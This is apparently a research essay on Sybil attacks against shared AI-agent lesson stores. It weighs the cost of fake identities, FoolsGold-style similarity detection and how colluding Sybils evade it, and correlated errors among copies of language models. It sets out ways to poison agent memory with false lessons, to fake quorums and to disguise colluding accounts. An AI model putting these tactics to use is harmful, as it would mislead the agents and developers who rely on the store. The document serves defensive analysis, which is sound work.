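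The GitHub data give a rough idea of which accounts an age rule would stop. About 32% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns were active for a single day, and an age rule might have blocked those until their operators learned to wait. But the accounts that starred projects in groups stayed active about as long as ordinary users who give stars.

There is little evidence on the price of an account with some standing. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a shop offering Google advertising accounts with a high level of trust for between £5 and €300. Even the lowest price is more than fifty times the British price of a phone check. However, this is one seller's price list for one kind of account, and it doesn't separate the value of an account's age from the value of a good payment history.

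Nobody seems to have measured what an extra organization costs an attacker. If a store accepts any name typed into a form, an organization costs no more than an account. If the store checks an official company register, the attacker has to pay a filing fee and perhaps maintain an address and file annual accounts. These costs differ widely between countries, so the estimate below assumes $100.

### The closest known case

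No one appears to have documented a Sybil attack on an agent lesson store. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the threat to agent systems in general, and its evidence of fabricated identities comes from Moltbook. In the laboratory, *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested a malicious agent that tried to plant a false record in its team's shared memory and use it to mislead the team on a later task. That memory kept records of solved tasks and retrieved the three most similar ones. It did not count contributors, so the attacker had no use for extra identities.

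The lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety, because cq's public commons is still closed to outside lessons.

The closest real case is ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains and recording feedback about them. A client can leave feedback from any blockchain address by paying a transaction fee. The software prevents an agent's owner from rating that agent, but the owner can use another address.

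*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all 173,473 registrations and 155,300 feedback records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The table gives the results.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

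BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers. About 45 of them were suspected Sybils, and they had affected the scores of roughly 3,500 agents, or 81% of all rated agents. Reusing a few identities on many targets therefore works in practice as well as in theory. *AgentValve* (2026), which proposes a safeguard for payments between agents, notes that more than 98% of the records include no proof of payment and no link to a task. A reviewer could therefore leave feedback without having used the agent.

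Agents registered in bulk are not always controlled by the same party. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half of the total, but some bulk registrations come from platforms acting for their customers. One platform on Base registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. The flags on reviewers are also inferences, and an honest monitoring service that rates agents from many addresses might look like a Sybil group.

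### The price of a quorum

The next table shows these prices multiplied by the quorums of 5 and 41 from the earlier examples and by the 312 organizations in Wilson's Stripe example.

| What the store counts | Price of one | 5 identities | 41 identities | 312 identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instance with free registration | About $0 | About $0 | About $0 | About $0 |
| Blockchain address, one record on Base | $0.0027 | $0.01 | $0.11 | $0.84 |
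| Blockchain address, one record on Ethereum | $0.055 | $0.28 | $2.26 | $17.16 |
| Account with a British phone check | $0.10 | $0.50 | $4.10 | $31.20 |
| Account with an American phone check | $0.26 | $1.30 | $10.66 | $81.12 |
| Account with a Japanese phone check | $4.93 | $24.65 | $202.13 | $1,538.16 |
| Account with established standing | £5 to €300 | £25 to €1,500 | £205 to €12,300 | £1,560 to €93,600 |
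| Registered organization (assumed price) | $100 | $500 | $4,100 | $31,200 |

These figures use prices from other kinds of systems and leave out the attacker's time. The blockchain rows also leave out the cost of funding each new address.

Failures raise the total, but not enough to matter much. Suppose that only 21% of American phone checks work, and that the store later removes 57% of the accounts, as GitHub did with accounts in fake-star campaigns. The attacker would need about 95 working accounts to keep 41, which would take about 454 attempts and cost about $118. The removals would also help only if they came before the confirmations had any effect.

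### The cost of a record

The prices above are mostly one-off costs of getting an identity. If a store also requires a history of useful contributions, the attacker has to build one for each identity. The total cost is then *n* × (*p* + *r*), where *n* is the number of identities, *p* is the price of one and *r* is the cost of building its history.

Suppose each account needs a record of 20 correct contributions, and each contribution takes 10 cents' worth of computing. The record then costs $2, almost eight times as much as an American phone check, and 41 accounts cost about $93 in total, including the phone checks. If the attacker uses all of them on 2,000 lessons, the cost is about five cents per lesson. Both assumed figures could be far off, but any record costs less per lesson when the attacker uses it on more lessons.

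The reputation rule in Wilson's draft requires confirmations from three other agents, so four Sybils could qualify one another with four correct lessons and twelve confirmations. The operator would do better to require confirmations from contributors it already has reason to trust, but it must then decide how to weight reputation, which a later section covers.

Most sellers of GitHub stars did not build track records for their accounts. He et al. found that 78% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns did almost nothing except give stars. About 15% looked more realistic, with code changes and projects of their own, though some of this activity may have been a disguise. Very few accounts joined discussions or proposed changes to other people's projects, activities that are harder to fake. But GitHub's star count gives every star the same weight, so sellers had little reason to do more. The data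 end in December 2024, and agents can now do much of this work, so a convincing record has probably become cheaper to build.

Whether these costs deter an attacker depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Xiong and colleagues propose that manipulating a reputation should cost more than it can earn. The seller of a rival payment service might recover $118 from a single new customer. An operator could raise the price of an identity, for example by requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, but honest newcomers would have to provide it too. At $100 per identity, a quorum of five would cost the seller $500, and an honest developer would have to pay $100 to confirm somebody else's advice about Stripe.

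## Can colluding contributors be recognized by how alike their contributions are?

An operator that makes identities easy for honest newcomers to get could still try to detect when one party holds several. Someone who runs fifty accounts for one purpose will probably use them all to push in the same direction, so the operator might compare what the accounts contribute. The best-known method of this kind is FoolsGold, which comes from federated learning. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh introduced it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) and extended the work in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020).

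FoolsGold defends against targeted poisoning, in which an attacker tries to make the model commit one particular error, such as reading a handwritten 1 as a 7, but otherwise work normally so that nobody notices. Sybils working toward the same error should send similar updates over time. Honest clients hold different data, so their updates should vary more. The server therefore reduces the weight of any client whose updates closely resemble another's.

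### How FoolsGold turns likeness into weight

The server first adds up everything that each client has sent. If Δᵢ,ₜ is client *i*'s update in round *t*, the client's history after *T* rounds is:

Hᵢ = Δᵢ,₁ + Δᵢ,₂ + … + Δᵢ,T

It is hard to infer a client's goal from a single update. Clients train on small random batches of data, so two Sybils with the same goal may send quite different updates in any one round. As updates accumulate over many rounds, these random differences shrink relative to the effect of the shared goal.

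The server then identifies which parameters matter for the comparison. In pictures of digits, for example, the black border never helps to tell a 1 from a 7, so Sybils could fill the corresponding parameters with random numbers to look different from one another without weakening their attack. FoolsGold therefore compares contributions mainly on "indicative" features, which it identifies by their large parameters in the model's final layer. It can ignore the other parameters or give them less weight.

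For each pair of clients, the server next calculates the cosine similarity of their histories, which measures the angle between them:

sᵢⱼ = (Hᵢ · Hⱼ) / (‖Hᵢ‖ × ‖Hⱼ‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two clients' update histories point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. With indicative features, the server applies the feature weights before this calculation. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the updates, which a Sybil can change freely, but changing their direction weakens the attack. The server records each client's highest similarity to any other client as vᵢ, so one close match is enough to make a client suspect.

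An honest client may resemble the Sybils by accident, especially if it holds genuine examples of the digit they are attacking. FoolsGold therefore includes a correction called "pardoning". If client *j* has a closer match somewhere than client *i* does, the server reduces *i*'s similarity to *j*:

if vⱼ > vᵢ, multiply sᵢⱼ by vᵢ / vⱼ

The idea is that a Sybil usually resembles another Sybil more than it resembles an honest client, so only the honest client gets the reduction.

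Finally, the server converts similarity into a weight. It subtracts each client's highest corrected similarity from 1, then divides all the results by the largest of them, which gives every client a value *a* between 0 and 1. The weight is:

weight = κ × (ln(a / (1 − a)) + 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1

The constant κ sets how sharply the formula separates clients. With κ = 1, the value used in the experiments, a client gets no weight if *a* is below about 0.38 and full weight if it is above about 0.62. The server multiplies each client's current update by its weight before adding it to the model.

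Suppose A and B are Sybils and C is honest. A and B have a similarity of 0.98, while C has a similarity of 0.70 with A and 0.65 with B.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity to another client | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Highest similarity after pardoning | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Subtracted from 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Divided by the largest value | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Final weight | 0 | 0 | 1 |

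Pardoning multiplies C's similarities by 0.70/0.98, which lowers the higher one to 0.50. This doesn't change the result here, because the division would have raised C to 1 anyway. But if a fourth client, D, has a similarity of only 0.10 with everyone, D has the largest value and gets full weight. C, which is honest, then gets a weight of about 0.53, but would get no weight without pardoning.

FoolsGold's procedure does not depend on the number of attackers. Krum and the trimmed mean require an estimate of that number, and the median requires an honest majority, because all three identify the honest group by its size or position. FoolsGold only compares clients to find pairs that are too alike. Each extra Sybil adds another match, so a larger group is easier to detect. The method does require some honest clients, and each category the model has to learn must appear in at least one honest client's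 data.

### What the experiments found

Fung and colleagues began by showing that one or two Sybils can corrupt a model that has no defence. Each of ten honest clients held examples of a different handwritten digit, and the Sybils held 1s labelled as 7s. One Sybil made the model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2%, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Two Sybils were enough because only one honest client held any 1s. Similarly, a few Sybils can win the vote on an obscure lesson because few honest contributors vote on it.

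The researchers then tested FoolsGold on four datasets, with 10 honest clients for handwritten digits, 10 for photographs of faces, 23 for records of network traffic and 50 for Amazon product reviews. The attacks included a single malicious client, five groups of five Sybils and, in the largest, 990 Sybils training on the digits alongside 10 honest clients. FoolsGold stopped most of these attacks, including the largest, without much loss of accuracy. It did worst against a single attacker.

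Fung and colleagues also compared FoolsGold with the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that discards the most isolated updates and averages the rest. Up to nine Sybils attacked the ten honest digit clients. FoolsGold withstood all nine, but the other defences failed as the number of Sybils grew, even though the researchers had configured Multi-Krum with the exact number. Multi-Krum did especially badly because each honest client held a different digit. The honest updates lay far apart and the Sybils' lay close together, so Multi-Krum discarded honest clients.

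These main results came from a simplified version that compared only the current round's updates and used all the features. The researchers tested the histories and the feature weights separately, in harder attacks where they expected these to matter. When they removed the final formula in the test with 990 Sybils, the attack succeeded. The example above suggests why. If each Sybil kept a weight of 0.04, all 990 together would count for almost 40 clients, against at most ten honest ones.

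### Are honest clients different enough?

The digit experiments suit FoolsGold well, since a client with only 3s would hardly resemble a client with only 8s. Fung and colleagues therefore varied how much data the honest clients had in common, from none to complete overlap, and did the same for five Sybils. Across all 25 combinations, on both digits and faces, the attack succeeded on at most about 1% of the targeted images. Even when all the honest clients drew on the same mix of data, their histories differed because they trained on random batches, while the Sybils' false labels made their histories similar.

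When a single attacker joined the network-traffic clients, FoolsGold wrongly flagged an honest client as colluding with the attacker and penalized both. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) warns more generally that honest participants with similar histories can produce false alarms. It also points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. Ten clients require 45 comparisons, and 100,000 require about five billion.

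In the 2026 hospital experiment by Tertulino and colleagues, FoolsGold scored 0.889 on ranking patients by risk when there was no attack. This was slightly above plain averaging, so it did not noticeably harm the honest hospitals. But these hospitals differed a great deal, with death rates from 0.11% to 10.5% in one of the simulated divisions, so a chain of nearly identical clinics would be a harder test.

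### Are Sybils always alike?

A lone attacker has no partner to resemble, so FoolsGold cannot distinguish it from an honest client. Fung and colleagues accept this and suggest running Multi-Krum alongside FoolsGold. In their test, five Sybils and a lone attacker struck at the same time. Each defence missed one of the two attacks, but together they stopped both. However, the researchers had configured Multi-Krum for one lone attacker. An operator would have to guess the number of unrelated attackers, which brings back the preset number that FoolsGold was supposed to avoid.

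Sybils can also vary their updates to look less alike. In one test, a pair of Sybils added differences irrelevant to the attack, and the attack succeeded when the server compared all the features. It failed when the server compared only the most important features, fewer than about 10% of the total. At around 1%, honest clients also began to look alike and accuracy fell. The operator therefore has to compare few enough features to expose the Sybils, but enough to tell honest clients apart.

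In another test, the Sybils coordinated to keep their histories dissimilar. This attack could succeed, but at one strict setting it needed at least ten Sybils for every honest client that opposed them. The researchers argue that an attacker would struggle to find the right setting without knowing how many honest clients there are and what data they hold. They also suggest comparing random parts of the histories, so that attackers can't predict what the server will check. But they concede in their 2020 paper that FoolsGold does not defend well against coordinated Sybils, and they limit their main claim to Sybils that train on the same data and stay in the system.

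A tenfold increase in Sybils is a serious obstacle if each one needs a separate phone, but less so at the prices in the previous section. If the same ratio applied to a lesson with five honest objectors, the attacker would need 50 accounts, costing $13 with American phone checks.

Tertulino and colleagues found that when Sybils sent identical updates, FoolsGold gave them no weight from the first round of the attack and scored 0.888 even when they made up 60% of participants. It also scored 0.892 against ten Sybils that trained on real records with reversed outcomes, an attack that defeated Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. But when five Sybils each added a lot of separate noise, their updates became less alike than those of the honest hospitals, which all reflected the same medical patterns, so FoolsGold penalized the hospitals. The Sybils' share of the total weight rose from about a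 third to all of it within 16 rounds, and the score fell to 0.464, slightly worse than chance.

This reversal is possible because dividing by the largest value always gives full weight to the client that least resembles the others. That client is honest in the worked example, but a sufficiently varied Sybil can receive the full weight instead.

This version of FoolsGold lacked the feature weights that the original researchers used to counter added noise. The weights might not have helped, since the noise covered every parameter, including the important ones. The attack also pushed the model in a random direction, whereas FoolsGold was designed for Sybils that try to cause a specific error. The experiment therefore does not refute the original claim, but it does show that the method can fail an operator who relies on it more broadly. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a 2025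 survey, still lists FoolsGold and similar checks among the countermeasures to Sybils.

Smaller amounts of noise did not defeat FoolsGold in the hospital experiment, but they did defeat the median when there were ten Sybils. No single amount of noise beat every defence. An attacker who knows which defence the server uses can choose the amount of noise to suit, and an operator should probably assume the attacker will find out.

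### Why the same rule would fail on lessons

Suppose five honest agents run into the Stripe fault separately and write almost the same lesson, with pairwise similarities of 0.95. An attacker submits a false lesson about Stripe, with a similarity of 0.20 to the others. If a store applied FoolsGold to the texts, it would give the five honest agents no weight and the attacker full weight.

cq's design takes the opposite approach. Wilson expects that when several agents in a company discover the same thing independently, it will become a high-confidence lesson in the company's store. One of cq's commands reviews a finished session for possible lessons, and if the store already holds one of them, the software shows the existing lesson instead of adding a copy. Spark similarly treats a restated lesson as supporting evidence. Repetition is normal among honest colleagues, as SAP found when it looked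 at contributions that had produced no new lesson.

The two approaches differ because repetition has a different value in each system. A model can learn to recognize 3s from the one client that holds them, so the server loses little by discounting clients that duplicate each other. A lesson store cannot check most lessons, and often the best evidence for one is that several agents met the same fault. Discounting similar lessons would discard this evidence, which the store was built to collect.

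But cq's approach is right only if the agents really did make the discovery independently, and their agreement doesn't show that. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this with a small example. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that two agents, each right 70% of the time, both report that it is true. If the second agent copied the first, the claim has a 70% chance of being true. If they investigated separately, the chance is:

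0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 84.5%

The store receives the same two reports in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both. That answer will be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of the cases. Better text analysis cannot remove this error, because the texts may be identical.

### Can wording reveal a common source?

Bara's proof does not rule out similar wording as a useful clue in practice. An experiment in the same paper tested this with a small language model that read memos about the revenue of fictional companies. For each company, the system collected four reports, either all from one memo or each from a different one. Bara then replaced the explanation in each report with text from a template, so that the wording could vary without affecting the revenue estimate. A program grouped the reports by the similarity of their explanations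 and treated each group as one source.

Across 200 companies, changing the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.43. Changing the true number of memos from one to four raised it by 0.04, which could have been chance. At a threshold tuned on other companies, the program wrongly merged 62% of the relevant pairs that came from different memos and wrongly separated 85% of those that came from the same memo. No threshold brought both error rates below 85%.

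The experiment was deliberately hard. The templates contained no information about which memo a report came from, so the program had little chance of finding out. Ordinary reports may contain more clues, and Bara accepts that similarity can be evidence of a common source. The result is weak evidence of how often such errors would occur in an honest store, but it is relevant to an attacked one, because an attacker also controls the wording. A language model can easily write the same false lesson in fifty styles. Bara cites 2026 work by Lee and Kim in which differently worded passages got past duplicate filters and created false corroboration.

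Similar wording is also weak evidence of collusion because honest agents may write alike. Two agents that run on the same language model may choose the same phrases (the next section looks at how alike such agents are). An agent that searches the store before it starts work, as cq instructs, may later repeat words it read there, in which case its lesson is honest but not fully independent.

A more promising clue is when contributions share a detail that separate observers would have no reason to share. Five agents that met the Stripe fault should agree about the status code, but they have less reason to give the same wrong version number or include the same irrelevant remark. A store could count agreement on the main point as support and treat agreement on accidental details as suspicious. Nobody seems to have tested this on agents' lessons, and an attacker who knew about the check could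 vary the details as easily as the wording.

### Confirmations have no wording to compare

A lesson store mostly counts confirmations. In cq, these contain no text of their own, so an operator can't compare their style or details.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to judge whether differently worded lessons agree or whether similar ones are suspicious. In its shared memory, each identity can endorse an entry's exact content at most once, and the entry becomes trusted after a fixed number of endorsements. But its guarantees depend on a limit to how many identities an attacker can control, and the operator still has to estimate that limit.

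An operator looking for common control can still compare which lessons each account has confirmed. Suppose the store records a 1 for each lesson an account has confirmed and a 0 for every other lesson, then compares these records as FoolsGold compares histories. Two Sybils that have confirmed only the same 20 lessons have a similarity of 1. An attacker would find it harder to use the same 41 accounts on 2,000 lessons, because the accounts would have identical records.

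The comparison would also flag honest colleagues. If two payment developers have each confirmed ten lessons, and eight of these are the same, their similarity is 0.8. FoolsGold's formula would give both of them no weight if the store also had a contributor who resembled nobody. But two Sybils that both confirm one false lesson, and nine different lessons each, have a similarity of only 0.1 and would keep full weight. They would still keep it if they shared three of their ten lessons, a similarity of 0.3. An attacker can therefore disguise Sybils by having them confirm extra lessons, which takes little effort if nobody checks that the account used the lesson.

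This comparison also requires the store to record who confirmed each lesson. cq's published format does not include that information, so only the server's own logs could supply it.

### What evidence supports the other signals?

Fung and colleagues reject defences that use social networks or maps of the interactions between clients, because a federated learning server usually lacks this information and collecting it could invade privacy. A lesson store may have more information about its contributors. cq's hosted service records which GitHub or Google account each user signed in with, and a server can log when each confirmation arrived and from which network address.

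Repeated joint voting is the best-supported sign of collusion. He and colleagues looked for this pattern and for nearly inactive accounts when they searched for fake stars on GitHub, and they caught most of the accounts in a known malware campaign. But their search recognized a group only when at least 50 accounts had starred many of the same projects. This works against sellers who use the same accounts for many customers, but it would miss someone who needed five accounts to meet a quorum on one lesson. Xiong and colleagues' flags on blockchain reviewers are weaker evidence, because an honest monitoring service could look the same.

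Very precise timing can reveal collusion. On Moltbook, researchers inferred from exact intervals between comments that one person controlled four accounts. But honest agents also act at similar times. If Stripe changed its software on a Monday morning, hundreds of unrelated agents might confirm the same new lesson by lunchtime, and promoting it quickly would be useful. Regular gaps of a few seconds would be more suspicious than a general burst, though an attacker can avoid both by waiting.

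**Shared origin** includes a common network address, payment method or deploying organization. Wilson's draft proposes that contributors prove who deployed an agent and which organization it belongs to. A match would be good evidence of common control, although colleagues in one office often share a network address, and unrelated customers of the same cloud company may share a range of addresses. A lack of matches is much weaker evidence that accounts are independent, because an attacker can spread them over several networks.

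Bara considers a related kind of record, which traces each report to its source material. Such a record can show that two reports used the same document, but it cannot rule out a hidden common source. Contributors also have a reason to conceal a common source if the store gives independent reports more weight.

Privacy protections could make these signals harder to use. Wilson suggests that agents might use cryptographic proofs to show that they had encountered an error without revealing which company was involved. This would also hide whether two confirmations came from the same company. Bara mentions a possible way around this, in which contributors would prove that their reports had separate sources without naming them, but leaves the design to future work.

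Some attacks leave no sign of common ownership. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes research by Cui and Du in which a few controlled agents argued so confidently in a debate that other agents joined their side. In a lesson store, the persuaded agents would belong to real, separate users and would confirm the false lesson from their own accounts. The report suggests mapping which agents influence which as a possible response to risks that appear only in the population as a whole.

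False alarms limit what an operator can do with any of these signals. In a hypothetical store with 10,000 contributors, 100 of them Sybils, a detector that found 76% of the Sybils, as on GitHub, would correctly flag 76 accounts. If it also flagged 1% of the honest contributors, it would add 99 more, and most of the flagged accounts would be honest. The 1% is an assumption, since the GitHub study doesn't give a rate that would apply to a lesson store. At this rate, it would be unfair to remove every flagged account. But if a human instead looked again at lessons whose confirmations came mostly from flagged accounts, honest contributors would face only a delay.

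## Should each agent instance count as one voice?

The best argument for giving each agent instance a voice is that a lesson store exists to collect experience, and the instances are the ones that have it. Suppose fifty instances under one account each write payment code for a different customer, with different programming languages, versions of Stripe's library and kinds of Stripe account. If all fifty see a refused request come back with the code 200, the fault probably doesn't depend on any of those details, which one instance working on one project could not have shown. A store that counted the account once would lose most of what the fifty found.

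Extra instances cost an attacker almost nothing, but counting each instance as one voice can be misleading even without an attack. Instances under one account usually run on the same model, follow the same instructions and serve the same operator, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the rest.

### Condorcet's theorem and its condition

The usual reason for trusting a large majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and errs independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is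 right 78.4% of the time, in a group of eleven 92.2%, and in a group of 51 more than 99%.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) defines a voter as independent if neither the other voters nor any external factor influences it. Copies of one model that never communicate meet the first condition but not the second, because they share their training. A common prompt or network gateway is also an external factor.

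The theorem's result also reverses when voters are wrong more often than right. A model may be right about 70% of lessons overall and still be wrong nearly every time about one obscure interface. On lessons about that interface, adding copies of the model makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from three language models, includes a simple model of how correlated errors affect a majority vote. If three voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time when their errors are independent, but 71.4% when the correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 1, it is right 70% of the time, the same as one voter. The model's assumptions are untested, so these figures are a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

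### How many voices are fifty instances worth?

The *effective number of voices* is how many independent contributors a set of correlated ones is worth as evidence. If *n* is the number of contributors and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two, the formula is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of reports comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for respondents who come in clusters. If each report has variance σ², the average of *n* independent reports has variance σ²/n. A positive correlation r between reports raises this to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent reports whose average would have this higher variance.

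With *r* = 0.5, fifty instances count as 50/25.5, or 1.96 voices. As *n* grows, the count approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation the instances never count as more than two voices.

| Correlation between errors | 5 instances | 50 instances | 1,000 instances | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 8.47 | 9.91 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.96 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

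Correlation between agents is a reason to discount them only when their errors are correlated. Two accurate agents will often agree because they are both right.

A related formula gives the risk that two contributors both accept a false lesson. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses it to study models that check one another. If each contributor accepts a false lesson with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept it with probability p² + r × p(1 − p). When *p* is 10%, a second confirmation cuts the risk from 10% to 1% if the errors are independent, but only to 5.5% if their correlation is 0.5.

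### How alike are copies of one model?

Copies of a model can give different answers because the software picks each word partly at random. This randomness would help if it varied the mistakes, but it often varies only the wording.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 graduate students put the same questions to a model fifty times each. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the 2025 model GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In a smaller check with ten samples per question, the corresponding error rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

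Some of this agreement came from the multiple-choice format, which lessons don't have. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content for only 56% of the questions, so the model had partly been choosing answers by their position in the list. Some of the questions may also have had faulty answer keys.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tests something closer to a small quorum. For each wrong answer to a trivia question, the study drew three more answers from the same model. All three repeated the mistake for four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by a Claude Sonnet model. The samples are small, but if the three confirming agents in Wilson's reputation rule were copies of the contributor's model, perhaps a third of such mistakes would pass.

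In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) applied the effective-number approach to teams of up to 30 copies, mostly of small open models. For copies of Qwen2.5-7B that answered separately, the fitted ceiling was about 1.1 voices on hard multiple-choice questions and 1.2 on GPQA. On arithmetic problems with free-form answers, the variety in 30 copies' answers was equivalent to almost five voices, but much of it came from different wrong numbers. When the researchers scored only whether each copy was right, the effective number again reached a fixed ceiling.

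That study's main measure counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so it understates the value of an accurate team. Five copies of Qwen3-8B that discussed their answers counted as 1.02 voices, although one copy alone was right 87.2% of the time.

The similarity between copies also varies by model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict how 340 people had answered two survey questions, ten times per person. The correlation between repeated runs was 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.60 to 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini. These are correlations between answers, not errors, so an operator couldn't use them as *r*, but they suggest that using one discount for every model would be too crude.

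### Do different models make separate mistakes?

An operator might try to solve the problem by counting only instances that run on different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

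On Helm, pairs did so 60% of the time, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even across companies, so better models will not necessarily make a store's contributors more independent. (The 60% is a rate of agreement, and putting it into the effective-number formula as *r* would be a mistake.)

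*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made a similar claim about open-ended writing, reporting strikingly similar output both within and across model families. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. In the original paper's best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time supposedly gave only two kinds of answer, but several methods of grouping the answers contradicted this. Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the paper had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would make almost any writers look alike. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the effect is real. Questions with known answers provide better evidence of shared errors.

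*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of effective voices. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent voices. With that correlation, a panel of any size could not exceed about 2.6.

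The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member (71.8%). Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. By the same formula, ten human annotators counted as about 5.8 voices, although this assumes the annotators are interchangeable.

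In Kohli's panel, two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly higher than the 0.39 for models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues read the judgments of 15 open models from their internal activity and found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the activity. Individual models' accuracy mattered as much as their diversity.

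Every model in a group can fail the same question even when the average correlation between them is low. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A calculation from pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it is based on so few problems, but no vote among the models could have answered those 17 correctly. The effective-number formula also uses only pairwise correlations, so it can make a large group look safer than it is.

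### Evidence that more agents still help

The evidence from programming is more favourable. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote versions of the same missile-defence program. This time, coding agents wrote 48 acceptable versions using various models and three programming languages. The researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

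Voting still greatly reduced failures. A single version failed 387 times on average and a group of three only 131 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Correlated contributors can therefore be worth consulting, as long as a store doesn't count each one as an independent voice.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) also found that recent models vary considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and two DeepSeek models each completed 43 of 61 tasks, but together they completed 51. Among tasks that at least one model could do, the typical overlap between two models' failures was only 20%. When Bertalanič and Fortuna mixed three families of small models in one team, the ceiling on hard multiple-choice questions rose from about 1.2 voices to 1.9.

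One possible reason for the difference is that a long programming task can go wrong in many ways, while a multiple-choice question tests a single belief that models may have learned from the same sources. Confirming a stored lesson can resemble either kind of task.

### Did the agent try the lesson, or only read it?

A confirmation can be a *trial* ("I tried this and it worked") or a *judgment* ("this looks right to me"). When a second copy of a model judges a lesson, it reads the same words with the same parameters, so its approval adds little to the first. When it tries the lesson, the outcome also depends on Stripe's servers and the customer's software. Trials by many copies can therefore test a lesson in many different settings, even though the copies share any flaws in the model.

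*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) separates the two. Its experiment used invented records, such as the state of a warehouse dispatch, and chose each record's true value at random. In ordinary steps, a model saw three earlier agents' reports and had to settle on a value without access to the record. In verification steps, software read the record itself. Because the value was random, a model without access to the record could not work it out by reasoning and could only pass on what others had reported. An agent judging a lesson about a fault that appeared last Tuesday is in much the same position, because its training data contain nothing about the fault.

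Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested judgments on a larger scale, drawing 25 answers per question from each of five open models on subjects such as common sense, expert knowledge and future events. None of five ways of combining the answers was consistently more accurate than a single answer. Making the models choose their words more randomly changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. Some pairs of models gave correlated answers (up to 0.35) even when asked to pick a letter after reading a string of random characters, a task with no correct answer.

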